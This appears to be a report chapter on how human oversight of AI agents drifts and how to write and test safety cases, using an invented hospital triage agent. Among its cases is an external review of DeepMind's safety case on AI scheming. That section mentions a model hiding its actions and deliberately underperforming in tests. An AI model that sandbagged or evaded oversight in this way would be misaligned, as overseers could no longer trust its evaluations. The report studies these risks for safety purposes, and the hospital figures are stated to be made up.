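The best measurements of how people's oversight changes with experience come from software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, whose users at the time had to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with 750 sessions.

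More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

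By mid-2026, users had moved further away from approving each action individually. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests. Nearly half of command-line users had written standing rules that let the agent run some commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

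Anthropic then changed the default way of approving actions from a person to software. In "auto mode", a classifier, a separate automated check, decides whether each action may go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a preview in March. It became available to everyone in July and the default for most individual and team subscribers in August, less than five months after the preview.

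### Telling justified trust from drift

Less approval may well be the right response to a reliable agent. A user who has watched it run the same harmless command two hundred times learns little from approving it again, and may do more good by watching for unusual actions. Part of the change may not involve trust, since some people took time to find the setting. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to delegate from the start, while more cautious people used the agent less or stopped using it.

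Anthropic also has evidence that the human approvals gave little protection. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped 13.6 percent of dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89 percent. Among real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, and the users who chose auto mode may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when it runs longer without interruption.

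None of these figures can settle whether users' trust is justified, because that depends on what happens in the actions nobody checks. Four kinds of data would help:

- The error rate in a random sample of unchecked actions, compared with the rate in checked ones.
- Where people stopped checking. Justified trust should be selective, with less checking of tasks the agent does well and as much as before of the others.
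- What people do after bad news. If they check more after a serious error or a new model version, they are responding to evidence.
- The same people's habits over time, so that a change in behaviour isn't confused with a change in who is using the agent.

A high interruption rate doesn't by itself show that users catch the agent's worst mistakes. They could be interrupting often because the agent is slow, which was one of the most common reasons Anthropic found.

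Behaviour may also be different in a hospital. Anthropic points out that people can run software to see whether it works, and compare and review it before release. Where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it, trust may grow more slowly, which would give the hospital more time. But nurses would also find it harder to learn when to step in, because they would rarely discover that they were wrong.

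The change of default matters to any institution that buys an agent. At first, business customers on the largest plans could choose whether to adopt auto mode, and Anthropic promised to email their administrators before making it the default. If a supplier did the same with the referral agent and nobody at the hospital read the email, the share reviewed could fall without anyone there deciding to reduce it. The contract should therefore require notice of changes to default settings as well as to the model.

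### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight control function, MCAS, repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS was conventional automation, not an AI agent, but it gained authority in a common way. Boeing designed it for rare manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail stabiliser about four times as far.

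Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to correct a malfunction within about four seconds. A 2020 report by the US House transport committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. In this report's terms, Boeing had assumed a high catch rate and measured it under conditions that were too easy.

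The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA didn't know enough about MCAS to assess it independently. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Boeing argued to regulators that MCAS's successful use in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the 737 MAX, although that plane's version had important differences that pilots weren't told about.

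Rasmussen's account fits much of this. Boeing was competing with Airbus and wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. The people who expanded MCAS, assessed its safety and wrote the pilots' manual worked on separate parts of the problem. Vaughan's account of senior reviewers who depend on the project team for information fits the FAA. Her account of repeated anomalies fits less well, because the first crash came less than 18 months after the aircraft entered service.

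After that crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and reminded pilots of the emergency procedure. Even with the danger known, the response still relied on the pilots.

In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, so some of what happened was deception rather than drift among people acting in good faith.

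### Australia's Robodebt scheme

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated calculation to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme, known as Robodebt, took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work and received benefits while unemployed for the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, and could get a demand to repay benefits they had been entitled to.

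Before Robodebt, staff looked into such mismatches, for example by asking employers for records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove that the debt was wrong. The scheme raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

The government received repeated warnings, which a royal commission set out in its 2023 report. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the department in charge of welfare policy advised that averaging income in this way didn't comply with the law. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal rejected debts based on averaging. The government didn't challenge those decisions in court, where a ruling would have been public and binding. In 2018, an outside law firm reached the same conclusion as the department's lawyers, but officials never had its draft advice finalised. The government conceded that averaging was unlawful only in November 2019, when it faced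 a case in the Federal Court.

The pressure to save money was strong because the government had already counted the expected savings in its budget, which fits Rasmussen's account. He thought the most promising remedy was to make the boundaries of safe operation explicit and visible. But here the boundary was the law, and lawyers had pointed it out before launch. The commission found that officials had withheld advice and misled others about the scheme's legality. A visible boundary therefore wasn't enough, because someone also needed the authority to stop the scheme and a reason to use it that outweighed the lost savings.

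For the hospital, these cases support the forecast about pressure more strongly than they support the idea that drift is always slow and innocent. If managers have already spent the money they expect to save by using less of nurses' time, they will be reluctant to hear that the nurses need to check more. The authority to restore a check should therefore belong to someone whose budget does not depend on removing it.

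### Whether anyone can see drift in advance

A sceptic can object that drift is obvious only in hindsight. Investigators start from a disaster and look back for relaxed rules, which they always find because no organisation follows all its rules. They don't study the hospitals that relaxed the same rules without harm or with better results. Vaughan's findings partly support this objection, since the engineers who saw the warnings at the time had reasonable grounds for not being alarmed.

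The usual reply is that some organisations can resist drift for decades, so it is neither inevitable nor invisible beforehand. The evidence comes from research on "high reliability organisations". From the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other hazardous operations that had surprisingly few accidents. The people running these operations faced the same cost and workload pressures, but they treated small errors as evidence about the whole system, let whoever knew most about a problem make the decision regardless of rank, and didn't take a quiet period as proof of safety.

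This reply has a similar weakness, because the researchers chose organisations already known to be reliable. Good habits may also not last. Snook concluded that the helicopter shootdown was a normal accident in a highly reliable organisation. After Challenger, NASA began tracking every anomaly and let engineers take part in the whole launch review. But its safety offices still got their funding from the activities they oversaw, and some improvements were later undone, as Vaughan reports. Columbia was lost 17 years after Challenger. A carrier crew also learns of a mistake within seconds, whereas the hospital may not discover a missed cancer for months.

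The hospital can answer much of the objection by writing down before launch what it would count as drift. It could, for example, count any fall in the share reviewed below 0.8 without a new measurement of the catch rate, whatever the reason. Nobody could then accuse it of finding the pattern afterwards. If the share falls and a random sample shows no extra harm, the hospital can report that the forecast was wrong.

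### The hospital after two years

Suppose managers at the invented hospital waive checks in one clinic after another, while nurses become less likely to notice an error in the decisions they still check. The agent doesn't change and keeps missing 2 urgent cases a week. All the figures are made up.

| Time since launch | Share reviewed (*s*) | Catch rate (*c*) | Errors nurses find a week | Urgent cases missed a week |
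|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 months | 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.17 | 0.83 |
| 12 months | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| 18 months | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 24 months | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

After two years the hospital misses 2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.40) = 1.6 urgent cases a week, more than the baseline of 1.5, so the claim that patients are at least as safe as before is now false. Neither change alone would have made it false. Halving the share reviewed would lead to 1.25 missed cases a week at the original catch rate, and the lower catch rate would lead to 1.2 with full checking. The managers who waived the checks may have correctly calculated the 1.25 figure using the catch rate from launch.

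Nurses would find fewer errors, which would again look like an improvement in the agent, and patients' later diagnoses wouldn't reveal the problem quickly. A rate of 1.6 missed cases a week is about 83 a year, compared with a baseline of 78, but the yearly total could easily vary by nine or so through chance.

The result also depends on which checks the managers waive. If nurses stop checking half of the decisions, and that half contains only a fifth of the agent's errors, the hospital misses 2 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.40) = 1.36 cases a week and stays below the baseline. The managers' trust would then be justified, but they could confirm this only by reviewing a random sample of the unchecked decisions.

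If errors are spread evenly, the smallest share of decisions that nurses can safely review is 0.25 divided by the catch rate. That share is a third at launch, when the catch rate is 0.75, and 62.5 percent if the catch rate falls to 0.40. If the catch rate is below 0.25, even reviewing every decision is not enough.

### Early signs and the choice of limits

Some signs of drift appear well before the numbers cross the baseline:

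- Waivers have no end date, or managers renew them without new evidence.
- Every change to the rules loosens them. A hospital that responds to evidence should occasionally tighten a check or withdraw a permission.
- Managers justify a change by the lack of problems in a place where nobody has looked for any.
- Someone revises the manual to match what staff already do.
- Staff in different clinics give different answers when asked what the agent may do alone.
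- Nobody on the team can explain why a particular check exists.

Any of these signs can have an innocent explanation. For instance, revising a manual to match good practice is sensible if someone has tested the practice. But several signs in the same quarter would justify measuring the catch rate early.

The hospital also has to choose between fixed limits and adjustable ones. A fixed limit, such as requiring nurses to review at least 70 percent of decisions, is easy to understand and hard to erode in small steps, but its effectiveness depends on the assumptions behind it. For example, at 70 percent, the hospital would exceed its baseline if the catch rate fell below about 0.36. People may also evade a strict limit. Rasmussen warned that excessive margins are likely to wear away unpredictably under pressure, and a nurse who thinks a check is pointless may click "approve" without reading.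 Anthropic similarly argues against rules that require a person to approve every action, though it has a commercial interest in the question.

An adjustable limit would change with the evidence. Nurses would check more when their catch rate falls and less in clinics where random samples show few errors, which allows for justified trust. But if the hospital always reduced checking to the safe minimum, it would use up the agent's whole benefit to patients and leave no safety margin. Repeated adjustments can also erode standards, as they did at NASA, where each decision built on the one before.

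It seems best for the hospital to fix the highest number of missed cases it will accept, say 1 a week, and let managers adjust the checking as long as the number estimated from the latest measurements stays within that limit. At the original catch rate, nurses would have to review at least two-thirds of decisions. At a catch rate of 0.50 they would have to review all of them, and below that the hospital would have to change how nurses check or take some decisions away from the agent. Any nurse or manager could tighten a check at once, but loosening one would require a recent measurement, an end date and the agreement of someone outside the department that would save money from the change.

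## Writing the indirect effects into the argument and testing it

After two years of waived checks and fading attention, the invented hospital misses 1.6 urgent cases a week, more than its baseline of 1.5. If its safety case includes only the claim that "nurses will catch the agent's errors", that claim is still true, because the nurses still catch some. A safety case gives warning of an indirect effect only if it includes the relevant assumption in a form that a measurement can contradict.

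### Turning assumptions into claims

An assumption about people becomes testable when it has a number, a period and a source of evidence. "Nurses will catch the agent's errors" might become "in the twelve months after launch, nurses will catch at least half of the agent's errors in the decisions they check, measured every quarter with planted errors". The hospital should base the number on what it needs to stay below its baseline, not on what nurses achieved in a pilot.

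Many silent assumptions are easy to spot in a draft because they are sentences about people with no number in them, such as "staff can revert to manual sorting if necessary". Others don't appear in the text, but the author can find them by going through each calculation and asking who has to do what for it to be right. The formula for missed cases, for instance, is right only if a nurse who finds an error corrects it in time.

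### CAE, Assurance 2.0 and the BIG argument

Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE) is a notation for drawing a safety case as a tree. Below the top-level claim is an argument for why a set of subclaims is enough to establish it, and each branch ends in evidence. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most widely used notation, has much the same structure but different names for the parts. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses GSN for a pump that gives patients insulin. The top-level claim, that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, rests on three subclaims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Notes beside the top-level claim define "adequately safe" and "routine use".

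A well-organized argument tree can still contain a bad inference. Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby built on CAE, makes this harder to overlook. Authors justify each step with a side-claim that explains why the subclaims are sufficient. They also search for defeaters and record each one with its answer. They aim for a case in which no credible doubt could change the conclusion, and someone must assess and openly accept any doubts that remain.

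The method also includes weighing evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the hospital's nurses find 30 of 40 planted errors before launch. This result is about 190 times as likely if their catch rate is 0.75 as if it is 0.5, provided the planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones and nurses find each one independently. A record that every nurse completed the training is about equally likely at either rate, so it provides almost no evidence about which is right.

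In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) at the University of York propose a wider argument that is balanced, integrated and grounded. It covers safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness, joins the social and technical parts of the argument, and builds on established safety practice. The difference would matter if the hospital missed fewer urgent cases overall but more among older patients. Someone writing the safety case with Assurance 2.0 could leave that out by choosing a narrow top claim, but following the BIG argument would require them to address it. The wider case takes more work. For one agent in one department, it seems sensible to use the BIG argument to choose the top claims and Assurance 2.0 to argue for each of them.

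Hawkins also recommends separating the argument about how people will operate the system from the argument about its design. Most indirect effects belong in the operational argument. A ward manager could then read only the few claims that depend on the ward.

### The hospital's argument

The hospital's top claim is that it will miss fewer than 3 percent of urgent referrals in the twelve months after launch. Before launch, it missed 3 percent. With 50 urgent referrals a week, the claim allows fewer than 78 missed referrals in the year, or 1.5 a week on average. The hospital still renews the safety case every three months, but the claim spans a full year because many indirect effects take longer than three months to appear. The existing system-in-context description defines what the claim covers.

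In a week when the agent is working, the hospital reaches its baseline when:

2 × (1 − *s* × *c*) = 1.5

1 − *s* × *c* = 0.75

*s* × *c* = 0.25

The share reviewed multiplied by the catch rate must therefore stay above 0.25. Weeks without the agent make the requirement stricter. If nurses who have lost some skill sort referrals alone for four weeks and miss 3 urgent cases a week, those weeks use up 12 of the 78. That leaves 66 for the other 48 weeks, or 1.375 a week, so *s* × *c* must stay above about 0.31. An author who assessed skill and checking in separate chapters could easily miss this link between them.

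To stay within the hospital's limit of 1 missed case in a normal week, *s* × *c* must be at least 0.5. The total for the year would then be at most 48 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 60 missed cases, leaving a margin of 18. The subclaims below refer to the twelve months after launch, and all the figures and tests are made up.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Strongest defeater | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent.** It misses at most 4 percent of urgent referrals | The developer's tests, and the hospital's own test on old referrals with known diagnoses | Letters change, for example because family doctors start using agents to write them | Nurses judge a sample of new referrals before seeing the agent's answer |
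| **Checking.** Nurses catch at least half of the agent's errors among the decisions they check | Nurses found 30 of 40 planted errors before launch | Attention fades when real errors are rare, which a test before launch can't reveal | Repeat the test every quarter, and withdraw the claim if the result is below half |
| **Authority.** Managers never reduce checking so far that *s* × *c* is below 0.5 | The agent's logs, and one register of all waivers | The managers who benefit from the savings also report how much nurses check | Someone outside the department reads the logs and can restore a check |
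| **Unaided skill.** Nurses working alone miss at most 6 percent of urgent referrals | They missed 3 percent in a test before launch, and they practise every month | A good average hides newcomers who have never worked without the agent | Report newcomers' results separately, and train them before they use the agent |
| **Coupling.** The agent is out of use for at most four weeks, and enough nurses are free to sort by hand throughout | The supplier's record of outages, and a drill with every product that uses the same model switched off | The supplier withdraws the model for good | A contract that requires notice, though the supplier might break it or go bankrupt |

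The side-claim is that these five subclaims are enough, because every missed urgent case happens either while the agent is working or while it isn't. The subclaims on the agent, checking and authority limit the misses while it is working, and those on unaided skill and coupling limit the rest. A defeater is that managers may waive checks in the clinics where the agent makes most of its errors, and then *s* × *c* would overstate the protection. The answer is again to review a random sample of the unchecked decisions.

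The agent's extra scan requests don't appear in the table. They make patients wait longer but don't change the number of urgent referrals the hospital misses, so they belong under a separate top claim about late test results. Without that claim, the argument above could be entirely correct while patients in intensive care waited too long.

### What to do about weak evidence

The subclaims differ in the quality of their evidence and in how wrong they can be before the top claim fails. The third column below gives the value of each quantity at which the year's total reaches 78 if every other quantity is at the limit the hospital claims for it.

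| Quantity | Limit claimed | Top claim fails at | Evidence about the coming year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's miss rate | 4% | 5.5% | Good, as long as the letters and the model don't change |
| *s* × *c* | 0.5 | 0.31 | Weak, because reviewers' catch rates vary widely between studies and no one has followed them for a year |
| Nurses' unaided miss rate | 6% | 15% | Weak, because the best studies concern pilots and colonoscopy |
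| Weeks without the agent | 4 | 13 | Fair for ordinary faults, weak for a withdrawn model |

The weak evidence on unaided skill is tolerable because the top claim would still be true if nurses missed five times as many urgent cases as before launch. The evidence on checking is a more serious problem because the 30 planted errors that nurses found are strong evidence about their checking in the month of the test, but little evidence about the following spring.

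The decision should reflect this difference. The person who signs could approve the deployment on condition that the next measurement of the catch rate is also at least half, and could bar the hospital from cutting nursing posts in the meantime so that it still has the staff to return to full checking or switch off the agent. If the hospital has no way to measure the catch rate, it shouldn't claim that checking makes patients safer. It could still let the agent suggest a priority after a nurse has recorded one.

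Even a well-supported top claim is limited, because it compares the agent only with the previous arrangement. Lee and colleagues point out that the people or systems an AI is compared with were often never formally certified. A 3 percent miss rate may already have been too high before the agent was introduced.

### An external review of Google DeepMind's case

People who write a safety case are badly placed to find its faults. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) gives a detailed example of how outsiders can find them. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the work for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind beyond clarifying the top claim at the start and letting the company comment on a draft.

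DeepMind argued that an AI model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it could hide its actions as well as the most skilled people can and had a basic awareness of its own situation. The company then reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model did not show these abilities to a sufficient degree in tests.

The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid influencing one another. They then checked its scope and logic, drew their own model of the system, and worked out how the AI could contribute to severe harm. They also looked for historical counterexamples and weighed the test results. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that an important part of a safety case fails.

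One of the reviewers' main findings was that the case had no adequate model of the system or its surroundings. It was unclear whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also included its tools, long-term memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" might have meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The case also didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers had to adopt their own definition.

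The reviewers also objected to the safety case's reliance on human oversight. DeepMind had assumed that employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found only a short analogy supporting this, and cited Knight Capital and CrowdStrike as counterexamples, where ordinary mistakes did enormous damage without anyone hiding anything. An AI can also produce more output than people can realistically check, and the case did not explain what the oversight would consist of.

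Their third counter-case was that the DeepMind case relied on assurance of the product alone. Tests of a model show how it behaves at one point in time. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power also require evidence about the organisation and its procedures, and the DeepMind case provided none. A hospital would make the equivalent mistake if it submitted the agent's test results without the subclaims on authority and unaided skill.

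The remaining counter-case was about the tests. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported narrow claims about the model's performance on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. For example, DeepMind had not ruled out that the model deliberately performed below its ability.

This review shows that a small team of outsiders can find important gaps using mostly public documents. Much of the benefit came early, since many of the later findings were already on the lists of doubts that members wrote after their first reading. A hospital that can't spare four person-months could still ask three or four people to read its case separately and compare notes.

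The review doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, or that AI safety cases are generally poor. The team looked at a single case and judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, though they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or published it as research. They also set out to show that the system wasn't safe, which is a good way to find faults but not to estimate how common they are. Some of their complaints were that the case didn't follow CAE conventions, and Bloomfield, a co-creator of Assurance 2.0, was on the team. The reviewers called the case unusually explicit compared with most public ones and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

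### A counter-case for the hospital

A reviewer of the hospital's case could use the same technique to argue that the hospital will miss at least 3 percent of urgent referrals. Doctors in Biro and colleagues' study caught only about a third of the errors in AI-drafted messages, so a catch rate of 0.40 is plausible. If managers also reduce the share reviewed to 0.6, the hospital misses 2 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.40) = 1.52 cases in a normal week. Over 48 such weeks, plus four weeks with 3 missed cases each, the total is about 85, which is above the limit of 78.

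The hospital can reply that its rule on authority forbids this, because *s* × *c* would be only 0.24. That reply works only if someone measures the catch rate soon after it falls. The counter-case therefore shows that the argument depends on the quarterly test, so the hospital can't postpone the test even when the nurses are busy.

### Leveson on confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. In slides titled *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson argues that people can always find an argument that a system is safe, whether or not it is, and that those who set out to prove safety will focus on evidence that supports it. Leveson concludes that regulators shouldn't certify systems on the basis of an argument for safety, and says there is almost no evidence that such arguments work.

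Safety case researchers largely accept the criticism about confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) call it credible. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

Their usual reply is to build challenge into the process instead of relying on the author's fairness. Hawkins has authors stop after adding each layer of the argument and look for ways it could be wrong. Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the British safety case regime for offshore oil, argues in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that a strong regulator has to challenge every case, and that Leveson pays too little attention to this. The hospital may have no regulator that will do so. In that case it would have to find its own challengers, and they shouldn't report to the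 manager who wants the agent.

Wilkinson also disputes a statement in Leveson (2011), *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. He found no source for it and says that published North Sea data don't support it. But he agrees that there are few rigorous studies of whether safety cases work. Major accidents are rare, and many other things affect them. A 2003 literature review that he cites found good support for the view that the British regime improved how companies identify and control hazards, but mixed views on its effect on safety culture.

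So nobody has shown that writing a safety case will make the hospital's patients safer. Leveson's objection is strongest against a case written to justify a decision already made. If the hospital starts with STPA, as suggested earlier, it will list ways patients could come to harm before writing any claims, and can use those scenarios as defeaters. The hospital also has to decide about the agent with or without a written argument. Without one, its managers would still rely on assumptions about nurses, but a critic would have a harder time finding those assumptions.

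### The Nimrod Review on safety as paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The fire started when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. A safety case completed shortly before had concluded that the aircraft was safe. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, and his 2009 report, *The Nimrod Review*, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The report found that the aircraft would not have been lost if the safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care.

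*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how this happened. The military had outsourced the safety case to the manufacturer. The engineers and crews at the aircraft's home base took no part in it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40 percent of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled.

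One of his general criticisms applies closely to indirect effects. Authors often described old aircraft as designed and ignored how they had aged. The hospital would make the same mistake if it described its nurses as they were on launch day. Their skill and attention can deteriorate too, and an inspector can't see that decline the way they can see wear in a pipe.

Haddon-Cave lists seven factors behind the accident, starting with poor design decisions in the 1960s, whereas Leveson's slides state that the inquiry placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. He calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended that the military write them in-house, keep them short, give front-line staff a major role, and rename them "risk cases" so that writers wouldn't begin by assuming safety. The military kept using safety cases but did not adopt the new name. *MASSC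 Issue 3*, the Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases for aircraft, includes a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod case as an example.

Under these recommendations, the hospital nurses who check the agent should help write the subclaims about checking, because they know, for example, whether anyone really reads the letters at the end of a shift. An outside consultant can help with the notation, but a document that only the consultant can explain is of little use.

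### Documents that nobody understands

Now that AI can write a safety case in minutes, a good one is weaker evidence than it used to be that its writers understand the system. Bloomfield (2026) warns in *Understanding* that automation can produce more documents, and more consistent ones, while people understand less about the system those documents describe. People may not notice, because they tend to think they understand a complicated thing until someone asks them to explain it step by step.

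Bloomfield proposes that the decision-maker write a Personal Understanding Statement, an idea Barrett and colleagues developed in their work on RobotCorp. In the statement, the decision-maker claims to understand four things well enough to decide: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and the reasons for considering that decision instead of an alternative. To support the claim, they must be able to reason about each one, explain it, challenge it, revise it, and predict what would happen if something changed. They can rely on someone else's understanding of a difficult part, but must record where and why.

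The statement also lists what the decision-maker doesn't understand and whether the decision depends on it. For example, the hospital's medical director might not know how the language model works internally, which is acceptable because the argument uses only the model's measured miss rate. If the director doesn't know how staff choose the planted errors, they should find out before signing, because easy errors would make the catch rate look too high.

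A reviewer could test the director's understanding by asking how many decisions nurses would have to check if the catch rate fell to 0.40. A director who understands the argument would answer that no amount of checking is enough, because even full checking would leave 1.2 missed cases a week, above the hospital's limit of 1. One who remembers only the break-even value would divide 0.25 by 0.40 and answer 62.5 percent.

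But the director could have an AI write the statement too, which would add another document that nobody understands. Barrett and colleagues suggest tests that would make this harder, such as having people defend the case without AI assistance or find the flaw in a plausible argument that an AI wrote. They haven't yet tried these tests on real decision-makers, so it isn't known whether passing them leads to better decisions, though a half-hour spoken interview would at least take little effort.

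The hospital can still use AI in this work, since an AI system may suggest defeaters that the staff would not have thought of. Bloomfield argues that an institution should judge such help by whether people understand the risks better afterwards, as well as by how much time it saves.

### A checklist for judging a safety case

- **What decision is the case for, and what exactly does it cover?** DeepMind's reviewers could not tell whether its case supported a deployment, or whether "the model" included its tools.
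- **Does every claim about people have a number, a period and a source of evidence?** "Nurses will catch the agent's errors" remained true while the hospital fell below its baseline standard of care.
- **Would the evidence look different if the claim were false?** A complete set of training records is about as likely with poor reviewers as with good ones.
- **Does the top claim survive if two subclaims are wrong at once?** A catch rate of 0.40 and a share reviewed of 0.6 bring the hospital to about 85 missed cases a year.
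- **Is there evidence about the organisation as well as the product?** DeepMind's case relied on tests of the model.
- **Do the authors describe people and equipment as they will be at the end of the period?** Military safety cases often ignored the ageing of the aircraft.
- **Did the people who do the work help write it?** Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base knew about its safety case.
- **Which risks are still open, and who accepted them?** Officials signed off the Nimrod case with 40 percent of its risks unresolved.
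- **Can the person who signs explain the argument without the document?** If not, a fluent text, perhaps written by an AI, may be hiding that nobody understands the risks.

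## Staging the deployment, measuring the effects and setting limits

In its safety case, the invented hospital promises that nurses will catch at least half of the agent's errors and that someone will test this every quarter. The tests will be of little use unless the hospital has pre-launch figures to compare them with and has already decided which results will make it stop the deployment. It should measure its baseline first, introduce the agent in a few clinics at a time, and keep measuring while it can still go back to sorting referrals by hand.

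### The baseline

An error in the nurses' 3 percent miss rate affects every later comparison. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give the usual 95 percent margin of error for a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

If the 3 percent comes from 750 urgent referrals, the margin of error is 1.2 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 1.8 to 4.2 percent, or 0.9 to 2.1 missed cases a week. At the low end, *s* × *c* would have to be at least 0.55 for the new arrangement to match the old one. At the high end, the agent would do slightly better than the nurses even if nobody checked it.

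Two years of old referrals would contain about 5,200 urgent cases and narrow the range to 2.5–3.5 percent. The break-even value of *s* × *c*, which is 0.25 on the best estimate, would then lie between 0.13 and 0.37. Most of those patients already have a diagnosis, so this work needn't delay the launch.

Besides old records, the hospital needs to test each nurse on a fixed set of referrals, record current waiting times for tests and scans, and list who may make which decisions. It can't measure how often nurses catch the agent's mistakes before they have an agent to check, but it can run the agent for a few weeks without showing anyone its answers. The hospital can later base the errors it plants on the mistakes the agent made on current letters during that time.

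### Introducing the agent in stages

The simplest study compares the hospital before and after launch, but anything else that changed at about the same time will look like an effect of the agent. *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions* (Chen, Hemming and colleagues, 2015) describes a hospital safety programme that ran from 2007 to 2009. Nurses' monitoring of patients improved markedly in the hospitals that took part, but it improved just as much in the comparison hospitals. Without that comparison, the programme would have received credit for what Chen and colleagues call a "rising tide", an improvement across the whole health system. Similarly, if a regional shortage of nurses raised missed cases everywhere, the increase would look like harm caused by the agent in a before-and-after study.

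In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the agent, then groups of sites switch to it in random order until all have it. Hospitals often have to stagger a launch anyway. The University of Wisconsin's hospitals chose this design for AI that helps with clinical notes because they couldn't give it to everyone at once, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*.

Random order matters because managers would probably start with the keenest clinics. Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015), in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?*, argue that randomising prevents this kind of systematic bias. Randomising doesn't remove the effect of trends over time, because observations without the agent come, on average, from earlier dates than those with it. Analysts have to adjust for these trends, but one contribution to the *Proceedings of the First International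 Conference on Stepped Wedge Trial Design* cites a review in which 67 percent of published trials had not.

The stepped-wedge design is also poorly suited to detecting slow effects, because every site has the agent by the end. In March 2026, four South Korean hospitals finished a twelve-month stepped-wedge trial of an AI system that predicts cardiac arrest. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* gives 2027 as the expected year for submitting the first results to a journal. If staff lose skill in their second year with the system, those hospitals will have no current comparison group without it.

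Keeping some units without the agent solves that problem for as long as they stay without it. In the Kenyan trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, researchers randomly gave 52 of 103 clinical officers an AI assistant, while the other 51 worked without it over the same months. The main danger is that the comparison group picks up part of the change, which Chen and colleagues call contamination. A nurse who uses the agent on Monday and sorts by hand on Tuesday isn't a clean comparison, and the decline in the Polish colonoscopy study occurred among doctors who alternated in this way. A clinic where nurses take turns to practise sorting by hand therefore can't also serve as the comparison clinic.

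| Design | Rival explanations it removes | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Lasting differences between clinics, since each is its own comparison | Any trend or event that coincides with the launch |
| Staggered introduction in random order | Shared trends as well, if analysts adjust for them | Effects that appear after the last clinic has started |
| Some units kept without the agent, chosen at random | Shared trends, including slow ones | Staff who move between units; chance differences when there are few units |

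The invented hospital has ten nurses, too few for the two better designs. If it kept a tenth of its referrals away from the agent, one nurse could sort them all, and comparing one nurse with nine others would be nearly useless. Several hospitals that buy the same agent could instead draw lots for their starting dates and share their results. The developer is best placed to organise this because it knows all the customers.

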